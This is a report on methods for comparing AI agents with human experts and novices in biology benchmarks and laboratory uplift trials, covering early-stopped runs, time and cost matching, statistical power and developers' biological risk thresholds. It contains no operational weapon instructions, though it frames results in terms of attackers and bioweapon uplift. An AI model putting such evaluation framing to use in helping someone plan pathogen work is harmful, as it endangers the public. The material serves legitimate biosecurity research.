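Cai and colleagues report scores with and without the runs that Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped early. On the software task, including or excluding those runs changes the order of the whole comparison.

| Agent or group | All attempts | Without early-stopped runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
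| Experienced experts | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With all attempts included, the two open-weight models score far below even the less experienced experts. Without the runs that stopped early, both score slightly higher than the experienced experts, by 0.02 and 0.03, and both overtake Claude Sonnet 4, which never stopped early. Those small leads over the experts mean very little because the new averages come from so few completed runs. It matters more that excluding the early-stopped runs moves both models from clearly worse than the experts to about as good.

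There is a good argument for leaving these runs out, since a user can see that an agent has stopped and restart it. At the rates in the study, Kimi K2 would need two attempts on average to finish the task and DeepSeek V3.2 between three and four, which is a small inconvenience. Wrong answers that look right are a much bigger problem for users, and researchers should not leave those out.

The same rule should apply to people. One of the less experienced experts apparently scored close to zero on this task. If that person simply didn't finish, leaving them out as well would raise the mean for the remaining ten experts to about 0.95, nearly the same as the scores of the two open-weight models. In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues did discard the two incomplete human submissions. This made little difference. Even if both had been on the robot task, which had the fewest experts, counting them as zeros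 would have lowered the mean only from 0.20 to 0.16.

Researchers can defend any of these rules, but a rule chosen after seeing the results invites suspicion. They can avoid this by choosing the main rule in advance and also publishing the scores under the other rules, as Cai and colleagues did for early stopping.

### What a checklist would have caught

Problems like these also occur outside biology. Wei and colleagues took their 115 baselines from evaluations of AI models in general. They note that people often claim "super-human" performance for AI, and conclude that existing methods cannot reliably measure the differences between people and AI. Their recommendations cover how to design, carry out and report a baseline.

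Several published requirements address the particular problems in ABC-Bench, ABLE and the long virology task.

| Problem | Requirement that addresses it |
|---|---|
| A few experts with mixed experience | State how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them (McCaslin and colleagues) |
| Groups too small to show a difference | Justify the sample size and state the smallest detectable effect (*Evaluation Cards*) |
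| Different instructions or materials | Use the same ones for both sides (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*), or report any important differences (McCaslin and colleagues) |
| Scores with a lopsided spread | Report statistics on human performance (McCaslin and colleagues) |
| Choices about which attempts to count | State which analyses the researchers planned in advance and how they handled flexible choices (*Evaluation Cards*) |

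Some of these requirements are too loose. A developer could satisfy the one on human performance by reporting that twelve experts averaged 0.33, without disclosing that seven of them scored almost nothing. It would be better to publish every expert's score, which would take a single line per task because each task had only nine to thirteen people.

The researchers disclosed many of these problems themselves, but only after they had collected the data, so better reporting would not have prevented most of them either. Liu and colleagues printed both versions of their instructions side by side and explained why the coding format may have held experts back. Zhang and colleagues described the missing section and warned readers about the mismatch in grading. A trial run with two or three biologists might have revealed that experts were losing marks because of their code, and someone comparing the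 two sets of instructions line by line would probably have noticed the missing section.

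## Matching time and cost

The experts in ABLE had one hour to plan a protein-design workflow, and Cai and colleagues conclude that models can write more comprehensive plans than experts "under time constraints". With a day, the experts might have written better plans than any of the models, or the extra time might have made no difference. Every comparison between people and an agent depends on a limit like this, and a different limit can change which of them does better.

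### Clock time, working hours, time until success and money

A time-matched comparison can use clock time or working hours. Clock time runs from start to finish and includes nights, meals and waiting for a computer. Working hours include only the time someone spends on the task. Five days of clock time might contain 40 working hours for a person, while an agent could work for nearly all 120 hours.

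Working hours are harder to define for an agent, because a user can run several copies at once. Ten copies that work side by side for an hour use one hour of clock time and ten hours of agent time.

Researchers can also fix the standard instead of the time limit, and measure how long each side takes to reach it. This measure, time until success, shows differences in speed that a time limit hides when both sides finish comfortably. But people who never reach the standard have no completion time. If two of ten experts succeed in two hours and the other eight never do, an average of two hours describes only the two who succeeded. Reporting the share of people who have succeeded by each hour avoids this problem.

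In a cost-matched comparison, if an expert costs $200 and one run of an agent costs $10, the agent gets twenty attempts.

Matching the agent and the human group on time, spending or number of attempts usually leaves them unequal on the others. If both get the same clock time, the agent will normally cost less, and if both get the same budget, it will normally get far more attempts.

### Why the leader can change with the limit

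In this invented example, an agent finishes a task in ten minutes and does not improve after that, while a person spends most of the first hour reading and then improves steadily.

| Time allowed | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 hours | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 hours | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The same agent could beat a person in a study with a two-hour limit and lose in one with an eight-hour limit, and both results would be correct. Agents lead early because they read and write much faster than people. They fall behind later if they can't tell what is wrong with their first answer, or if they keep making small changes to an approach that will never work.

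An agent's score can rise with a longer time limit because its user can run it again. If each ten-minute attempt has a 5% chance of success, four hours allows 24 independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Someone has to pick out the successful attempt, so a longer limit helps an agent most on tasks where answers are easy to check.

### The limits in the biology studies

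All of the limits below are maximums.

| Study | Task | Who | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench | Each of the three tasks | Experts | 5 hours |
| ABLE | Planning the workflow | Experts | 1 hour |
| ABLE | Running the design software | Experts | 4 hours |
| ABLE | Choosing the best variants | Experts | 2 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology, pathogen, molecular biology and LAB-Bench questions | Novices | 1.5 hours a question |
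| Zhang and colleagues | Written questions with an expert baseline | Experts | 15 to 30 minutes a question |
| Zhang and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | Novices | 4 hours a question |
| Zhang and colleagues | ABC-Bench | Novices | 5 hours a task |
| Zhang and colleagues | World Class Biology | Novices | 6 hours a question |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long virology task | Novices | 13 hours |

The novices' time limits are in working hours, because Zhang and colleagues told them to pause their timers during breaks. The 13-hour limit for the long virology task consisted of two hours for reading, one hour for the first part and two hours for each of the other five parts.

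The agents in ABC-Bench and ABLE had limits on reasoning that cannot be converted into hours. Liu and colleagues ran each model with the most reasoning its developer allowed. Cai and colleagues used a high reasoning setting or a cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These studies are not time-matched, because they compare what people managed within a few hours with whatever the agent had produced when it stopped.

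It is unclear how much a longer time limit would have helped the experts. In ABC-Bench, more time to find coding errors could have made a large difference on the fragment task.

In ABLE, the experts rated how pressed for time they felt on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Limit | Experienced experts | Less experienced experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the workflow | 1 hour | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Running the design software | 4 hours | 3.6 | 4.0 |
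| Choosing the best variants | 2 hours | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Both groups felt the most time pressure on the software task, even though it had the longest limit. The differences are small, and there were only eleven people. But the experts as a whole tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on this task, so an extra hour or two might have put them ahead.

The experts often ran out of time for technical details on the planning task, so it is the more obvious candidate for a longer limit. But the experienced experts rated their own success on it at 4.1 out of 5, while their mean score was 0.58. People who think they have written a good plan may not use extra time to look for missing steps. A list of what the plan had to cover might have helped the experts more.

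### Do novices with AI still beat experts in equal time?

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But on the written tests, the novices could take three to six times as long as the experts.

The study collected the data needed for a fairer comparison. Every half-hour, participants submitted their best answer so far and said how confident they were in it. The answers from the first checkpoint are the natural ones to compare with those of an expert who had 30 minutes. The paper graphs the scores but describes them only in general terms. Scores in the AI group rose over time on most benchmarks, including the pathogen test, while the control group's hardly changed.

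Novices with AI therefore gained some of their final score on the pathogen test after the first half-hour. They may also have gained their lead over the experts in that time, because the lead was only a few answers. They finished 0.103 ahead on the pathogen test, which is about four answers if the AI group answered each of the 40 questions once, and 0.055 ahead on the virology test, or about three answers out of 60. If later work corrected five of the novices' answers on the pathogen test, or four on the virology test, the experts were ahead on that test at 30 minutes.

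These two tests therefore do not show that novices with AI beat experts in equal time. However, an equal time limit would probably have left the novices with most of the AI help they had. They used Deep Research, which had an hourly limit, in only 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI, and they could have asked the ordinary models their questions within minutes.

On the molecular biology test, the experts were ahead despite having less time, so equal limits would probably have widened the gap.

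The fragment task from ABC-Bench is the clearest case in which unequal time does not explain the novices' lead, because novices and experts both had up to five hours. The coding format may explain part of the lead.

Researchers could also equalise time on the written tests by giving experts 90 minutes. The control group's flat scores suggest that extra time with a search engine helps novices little on these questions, but experts might gain more because they can judge what they read. More time can also lower scores, since the AI group's scores on the long virology task fell slightly as the hours passed.

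### Measured curves from machine-learning research

None of these biology studies reports numerical scores at several time limits for both people and agents. The best measurements come from machine-learning research, where a computer can score each attempt.

In 2024, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), a set of seven research-engineering tasks. 61 human experts made 71 attempts at the tasks, each lasting eight hours. When agents and experts each had two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours are a total over several separate attempts, so this result does not show what one person could do in four uninterrupted working days.

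The agents used models from 2024, so these figures don't show where the curves cross today. They still clearly show that the order of humans and agents can depend on the limit.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) limited both people and models to 40 hours of running time on one graphics processor and 120 hours of clock time for each attempt at one of its eight machine-learning problems. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The study paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. It evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026.

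The people and the models only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everybody, so an expert with good ideas lost little by being a slow programmer. A biology benchmark could copy this arrangement to remove the handicap that probably lowered the experts' scores in ABC-Bench.

The main measure in TasteVal is a form of time until success, counted in processor hours. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours (interval about 9 to 35) to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The multiplier for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 0.07, so the best expert needed about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

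Newer models also make better use of a long time limit. After 30 processor hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models often found one workable solution and then only adjusted its settings. In RE-Bench, people overtook agents with more time, but in TasteVal the best model is still ahead of the experts at the end of a much longer limit. The two studies used different tasks, so it is unclear exactly how much of this change is due to better models.

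The apparent rate of progress depends heavily on what the researchers hold equal. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The multiplier doubles when a model reaches the experts' score in half the time, even if its score then improves very little.

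### What equal limits leave unequal

TasteVal gave experts and agents the same clock time, but agents could do more work in it. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of an expert's run at $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour. Even if all of that were pay, it would cover only about 77 hours, whereas an agent could work for all 120 hours. The processor limit also excluded a model's own reasoning, so only the clock limited how much it could reason between experiments.

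Jaffe and Sherburn's choice of baseline favoured the humans. On each problem, they compared each model's average over six runs with the best human attempt, out of an average of three. The best of three experts drawn at random from a population will, on average, be at about its 75th percentile. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore beat a higher standard than the average expert, which makes its lead more convincing. But with so few people on each problem, the baseline depends heavily on who they were.

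The results may not carry over to biology, because the problems in TasteVal give quick and clear feedback. Scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison still had the scores, but it fits the idea that agents use long hours well when they can see whether they are improving. A biologist or an agent designing a protein may have to wait days for laboratory results that show whether the design has improved.

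### What a cost comparison has to include

No published biology study appears to have matched people and agents by cost. The papers on ABC-Bench and the novice trial state what participants earned, while Cai and colleagues say only that they paid people for their time. None of the three papers compares this pay with the cost of running the agents.

Some machine-learning studies do compare the costs of agents and experts. Jaffe and Sherburn cite work that METR published in July 2026, which found that agents were approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on some optimisation tasks. In TasteVal itself, a run of Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282, so the cost of one expert's run would pay for 32 agent runs. The full human baseline took the best attempt from an average of three experts on each problem, which cost as much as nearly a hundred agent runs.

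A fair comparison has to include more than wages and the price of the model.

- **Wages.** The pay of baseliners may be lower than the price of the same work on the open market. Five hours at the $119 an hour used in TasteVal would cost $595, almost three times the $200 that an expert in ABC-Bench received. Preparation also costs money if people need to read about the subject first.
- **Model usage.** This depends on how a developer sets up the agent as well as on the model's price. Jaffe and Sherburn cut one part of their model costs to about a fifth by reusing stored text more efficiently, with no change in performance. They also tried making Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. Its total cost rose by 53% and its multiplier by an estimated 38%, although the second figure could easily be due to chance.
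- **Repeated attempts.** Failed runs cost money too. So do refusals, although a model that refuses immediately costs little.
- **Checking.** Somebody has to find out whether an answer is right, and a novice may be unable to do so at any price.
- **Equipment and setting up.** In TasteVal, 40 hours of processor time at $2.50 an hour cost $100, more than a third of the price of a Claude Opus 5.5 run. Installing software costs time and expertise too, which the agents in ABLE were spared.

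### A worked example

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what the ABC-Bench fragment task costs. An expert receives $200, and a novice who works the full five hours at $50 an hour receives $250.

The example sets the cost of model usage at $101, the average in TasteVal when Claude Opus 4.8 designed, wrote and ran its own experiments. That price covers research with up to 40 processor hours, so it is probably far too high for a task that people do in an afternoon. The example also assumes that a novice's AI use costs as much as the agent's, and that a biologist checks each answer for one hour at $41, roughly what the experts in ABC-Bench earned per hour.

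| | Expert | Novice with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the work | $200 | $250 | $0 |
| Model usage | $0 | $101 | $101 |
| One hour of checking | $41 | $41 | $41 |
| Cost of one attempt | $241 | $392 | $142 |
| Mean score | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

An agent's attempt costs less than an expert's, even with a deliberately high price for the model. An attempt by a novice with AI costs the most, enough to pay for two attempts by an agent. The scores come from different studies and models, so only large differences between them are informative.

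A buyer who needs a completely correct answer should look at the cost per success:

cost per success = (pay + model usage + checking) / success rate

One of the twelve experts gave a perfect answer. At that rate, hiring a new expert for each attempt would cost an average of 12 × $241, or $2,892, per perfect answer. Every answer Claude Opus 4.6 gave was perfect, but it refused 58% of attempts. If every refusal cost as much as a full attempt, a perfect answer would cost $142 / 0.42, or about $338.

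The experts' cost is inflated because many of them failed because of problems with their code. Even so, they would have to give a perfect answer 71% of the time to bring their cost down to $338. The agent's cost could be too low, since some models consistently refused particular versions of a task, and paying for more attempts at those versions would not help.

A cheap agent's relative cost advantage shrinks as checking becomes more expensive. With one hour of checking, an agent's attempt costs 59% as much as an expert's. With five hours, it costs 76% as much ($306 versus $405). When work takes longer to check than to do, the success rate matters far more than the price of the model.

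Matching cost would also change the comparison on the written virology questions. Zhang and colleagues paid novices $28 an hour for written tasks, so ninety minutes of a novice's time costs $42. At $41 an hour, that buys about an hour of an expert's time, at least twice as long as the experts had. Including the cost of the novice's AI use would add a little more expert time.

### Which match suits which question

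A research employer choosing between an agent and a biologist should compare them at equal cost and count only usable results. Equal hours matter little if both can meet the deadline. The comparison should use market wages and include the cost of checking the work, since the employer will have to pay for it. The biologist should also be free to use AI if the employer's staff normally do. ABC-Bench and ABLE prohibited AI use, so neither directly provides the comparison the employer needs.

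Clock time matters most to an attacker in a hurry. Someone who fears discovery may have days rather than months, and a model that gives a usable answer in ten minutes could make possible an attempt that would otherwise take too long. The right comparison gives human experts and agents the same short deadline, even if the experts would do better with another day, and lets several copies of an agent run at once. Strict limits, such as the single hour for planning in ABLE, come closest to this situation.

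A patient attacker has time for many attempts, so the important question is whether they ever succeed. The 90 minutes that Zhang and colleagues gave novices are more realistic for this case than a strict 30-minute match with experts, because a patient attacker would willingly spend an extra hour on each problem. The comparison should run for weeks or months, allow repeated attempts within a stated budget, and report how many people have succeeded by each date. It also needs a control group with the same time but no AI, since some people will eventually succeed without it.

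Among studies of written or computer-based work, RAND's seven-week trial comes closest to this. But it used models from 2023 and measured the quality of the final plans, not when teams reached a given standard. How much current AI helps someone with months to spend is therefore still largely unmeasured. A short trial could overestimate the effect if people without AI later catch up, or underestimate it if people with AI keep improving while the others stop.

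## Whether computer-task results carry over to the laboratory

The agents and people compared so far produced answers, plans and programs. To cause harm with a pathogen, somebody would also have to make it in a laboratory. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer about laboratory work from a score on a computer task.

A computer task tests knowledge and planning, but bench work also takes manual skill, familiarity with the equipment and tacit knowledge. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives troubleshooting as an example. When a delicate experiment fails, someone has to work out why and fix it, a skill nobody learns from a textbook alone.

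In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence against misuse, arguing that the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. Their argument is expert judgement rather than measurement, and draws on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience at SecureBio.

By early 2025, high scores on computer tasks had made the disagreement pressing. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026) notes that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do bench work they could not otherwise do. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a laboratory trial.

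### The trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit, organised the trial, which ran from June to August 2025 with 77 novices in the AI group and 76 in the internet group. Participants attempted five tasks: accurate pipetting, cell culture, cloning, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no protocol or human guidance, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI group used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the safety filters switched off.

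The main outcome was success at all three of the core tasks, which were cell culture, cloning and virus production.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 |
| Cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 1.58 |
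| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture comes closest, with a p-value of 0.059, but Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and significant on the one-sided test. That result is less reliable because people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep attending, although the two groups lost almost the same number of people.

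The cell culture result is also relevant to the argument about tacit knowledge. Biologists usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices succeeded at cell culture with a search engine and no teacher. Hong and colleagues describe this success rate as much higher than anticipated, though they had assumed 53% when choosing the size of the trial. They were much further off on cloning, where they had expected 58.5% of the internet group and 85.5% of the AI group to succeed, but fewer than one in five did in either group.

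### How AI could lead on most tasks and trail overall

The AI group did better on two of the three core tasks but slightly worse on the whole sequence. This is possible because so few people completed the whole sequence, four with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Based on the rates in the table, only one or two people with AI and about one without it would have completed all three core tasks if success on each had been independent of success on the others. The actual numbers were higher because people who managed one task tended to manage the others, and because nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. The main result therefore depends on nine unusually capable novices, and chance played a large part in which group they joined.

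This is also a reason for caution about estimates such as the one for ABLE, in which Cai and colleagues multiplied the success rates of separate steps. Doing the same for the novices would have underestimated their completion rate by a factor of nearly three in the AI group and more than five in the internet group. The error may be smaller for an agent if its failures at different steps are less correlated than a person's.

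### The estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that combined the evidence from all five tasks and allowed for differences in ability. They chose this analysis after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success on a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

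For the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio was 0.79. The model attributes the AI group's small deficit mostly to chance, because that group did better on most of the separate tasks. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different kinds of bench work, but less so if it helps with only some tasks, as the cloning result might suggest.

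A ratio of 1.4 is small compared with the gain on computer tasks, where AI multiplied novices' adjusted accuracy by about 3.4. But the interval extends up to 2.62, and a ratio that high would raise the internet group's completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

The trial ruled out the effect that specialists had predicted, when measured as a difference in completion rates. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a gain of 15 is implausible. However, the forecast ratio of 2.25 falls inside the interval for the raw ratio, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters could therefore still be right about AI's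 relative effect and have been too optimistic only about how well novices would do.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Even the upper limit of the 2025 result is about half that gain.

### Faster, but not clearly more successful

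Hong and colleagues also measured how long people took, using the restricted mean survival time. This is the average time people took to succeed, counting anyone who had not succeeded by a chosen cut-off as having taken the whole period. The name comes from medicine, where researchers often study time until death, but here the event is success, so a lower number is better.

Suppose ten people work with AI and ten without, and five in each group succeed. Those with AI succeed on day 10 and those without on day 20. With a cut-off at day 50, the averages are:

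with AI: (5 × 10 + 5 × 50) / 10 = 30 days

without AI: (5 × 20 + 5 × 50) / 10 = 35 days

AI has not changed the completion rate at all, but it has saved an average of five days.

In the real trial, the average time to succeed at cell culture was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, with a cut-off at about 53 days. These are calendar days, since there were only 39 sessions. The six-day difference is about four sessions, or 17 hours at the bench, and its 95% interval is one to eleven days (p = 0.02). Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. The trial therefore showed a significant gain in time on this task, but no significant gain in completion.

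The two findings overlap because the average time counts everyone who failed as taking 53 days. A group's average therefore falls when more of its members succeed, even if nobody works faster. Excluding people who dropped out, the published figures imply that successful novices took about 24 days with AI and 28 without. If AI had raised the completion rate but successful novices had still taken 28 days, the averages would have differed by more than three days. The higher completion rate therefore accounts for over half of the six-day difference.

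The result also warrants some caution because it was one of six such comparisons in an exploratory analysis, and a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so a late success in cell culture may only mean that the participant spent the early weeks on cloning.

There was no saving for the full core sequence, where the averages were 52.0 days with AI and 51.9 without. Almost nobody finished, so both averages are close to the cut-off, and a measure of time to success can't detect much of a gain in speed.

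Partial progress is more informative in that situation. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. The share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for all but the last step of cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps. It gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

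### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

The only other published trial of this kind with full results is much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and gave them a common three-day task with harmless bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. Each person could try twice.

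| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The success rate at the first attempt was three times as high with AI (three of five people) as without it (one of five), but this difference could be due to chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would be in the AI group about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, a standard test would find a significant difference only if the groups differed by at least four successes. The comparison after two attempts is even weaker evidence, because specialists helped anyone who was stuck.

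A study with ten people showed some of the ways AI can go wrong at the lab bench. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but o1's long answers slowed people down. These observations don't show how often such problems occur, but a larger trial could look for them.

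The Los Alamos researchers advise choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that there is room to measure any gain from AI. The core sequence in the larger trial met that standard, but almost nobody with AI could complete it either.

### Why AI did not help more people finish

The larger trial suggests that AI gave novices a small benefit in the laboratory, although most of the intervals include zero. No real benefit would be the simplest reading, but it fits the results for individual steps and for cell culture less well.

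The low completion rate explains much of the null result. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Only 6.6% of the internet group did, which left the trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a completion rate of about 12%. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17%, about a quarter of the time.

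Participants may also have used the AI badly, as novices in the computer-based study apparently did. Those with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success in cell culture. This is weak evidence that poor use of AI was not the main problem, because if it were, people who used AI more might be expected to do better. But the estimate is imprecise, and the amount of use is a poor measure of skill, since someone who is stuck will ask more questions than someone whose cells are growing well.

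Bad advice from the models is better documented. In the cloning task, participants had to choose DNA and materials before they started, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told a reporter that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

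*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' transcripts, reached a similar conclusion. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle for novices.

Computer tasks are supposed to test work such as choosing DNA and materials. Where novices failed in the laboratory because they had been told to use the wrong materials, the gap between computer and laboratory results came from an error of knowledge. A better model could correct that error without anyone improving their manual skill.

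### Models since then

Later models seem to give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues find that the advice of 2026 models is more accurate than that of mid-2025 models. In one example, a newer model recommends the right DNA fragments and assembly method where an older one got both wrong. This is good evidence that the 2025 result understates what current models could contribute to cloning, but not that more novices would finish, because they would still have to do the bench work, and fewer than one in five succeeded at virus production even with AI.

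No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. The AI group in the 2025 trial had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and its other models were older. Active Site plans to repeat the study. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and identifies a shortage of skilled staff, not money, as the main obstacle. It also calls for pilot studies on how to measure what AI adds for experts, since the published laboratory trials have all used novices.

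A real attempt might go differently for reasons other than better models. The trial supplied a working laboratory and every material, which a person acting alone would have to obtain, and this makes novices look more capable than they would be. It also limited people to 156 hours, barred them from studying at home and cut them off from anyone who could advise them, all of which make them look less capable. Nobody yet knows which set of conditions matters more, and GovAI accepts that such trials could overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside them.

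### When a robot does the handling

Novices need less manual skill if a machine handles the liquids. Liu and colleagues tested this with the robot task from ABC-Bench. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model of the same generation as those in the 2025 trial. A real robot ran the model's programs, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had joined correctly in all three runs.

A human assistant gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, photographs of the robot's layout, and the position and concentration of the DNA. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the code. When the robot's software rejected a program, the assistant passed on the error message without suggesting a correction, and the model consistently fixed the error in one try.

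The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model did not always check its own work in the simulator, whereas the laboratory assistant kept reporting errors to it until the program ran. A computer score can therefore understate what an agent achieves in a laboratory if someone is there to run the program and report what happened, which requires little knowledge of biology.

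Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The check also had no human comparison group, so it does not measure uplift. Most importantly, someone had already chosen a suitable kit and the right DNA, a choice the models often got wrong in the novice trial. The check shows that a program for one well-documented procedure can work on a real robot, but it leaves out the part of cloning where many people with AI failed.

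More ambitious systems still depend on people in similar ways. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells, and its developers did not test whether it let novices do something they could not do before.

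## How the comparison decides between uplift and dangerous capability

Developers release models long before researchers have settled how scores on computer-based tests relate to performance in the laboratory. At each release, developers have to decide whether the model has crossed a risk threshold in their safety policy. Most thresholds in biology describe a person or team and what AI would let them do. The relevant comparison therefore depends on the threshold, and strong evidence for one threshold can be irrelevant to another.

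### Relative gains and absolute abilities

Uplift means that people do better with AI than without it, while a dangerous capability means that a model, or somebody using it, can do a dangerous thing at all. The invented results below show how far the two can diverge. They count as uplift if AI at least doubles the success rate (a relative standard), and as a dangerous capability if at least half of the people with AI succeed (an absolute standard).

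| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Relative standard met? | Absolute standard met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 55% | 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 60% | 70% | 1.2 | No | Yes, but also without AI |

A developer that looked only at ratios would worry about the top row, where AI adds three successes per hundred attempts, and ignore the third, where it adds 20. If it looked only at absolute success, it would blame AI for the result in the bottom row, even though most people could already do that task.

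Ratios also have a ceiling of one divided by the control group's score, because nobody can score more than 100%. On the long virology task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices without AI scored 0.58, so even perfect scores with AI would have given a ratio of only 1.7. Anthropic named a ratio of 2.0 in advance as an important signal in its trial of Claude Opus 4.5 with PhD-level biologists. That ratio was attainable because the control group scored 0.34, but it would be impossible on an easier task where the control group scored above 0.5.

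### The people in Anthropic's thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

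Anthropic's threshold is a relative standard, so the natural test is a trial in which science graduates work with and without AI. But Anthropic doesn't define the threshold's term "significantly" or specify what the people without AI may use. The threshold also covers the whole project, from obtaining the weapon to using it, which no trial could safely or legally reproduce. Researchers can only test parts of the project and use those results to argue about the whole.

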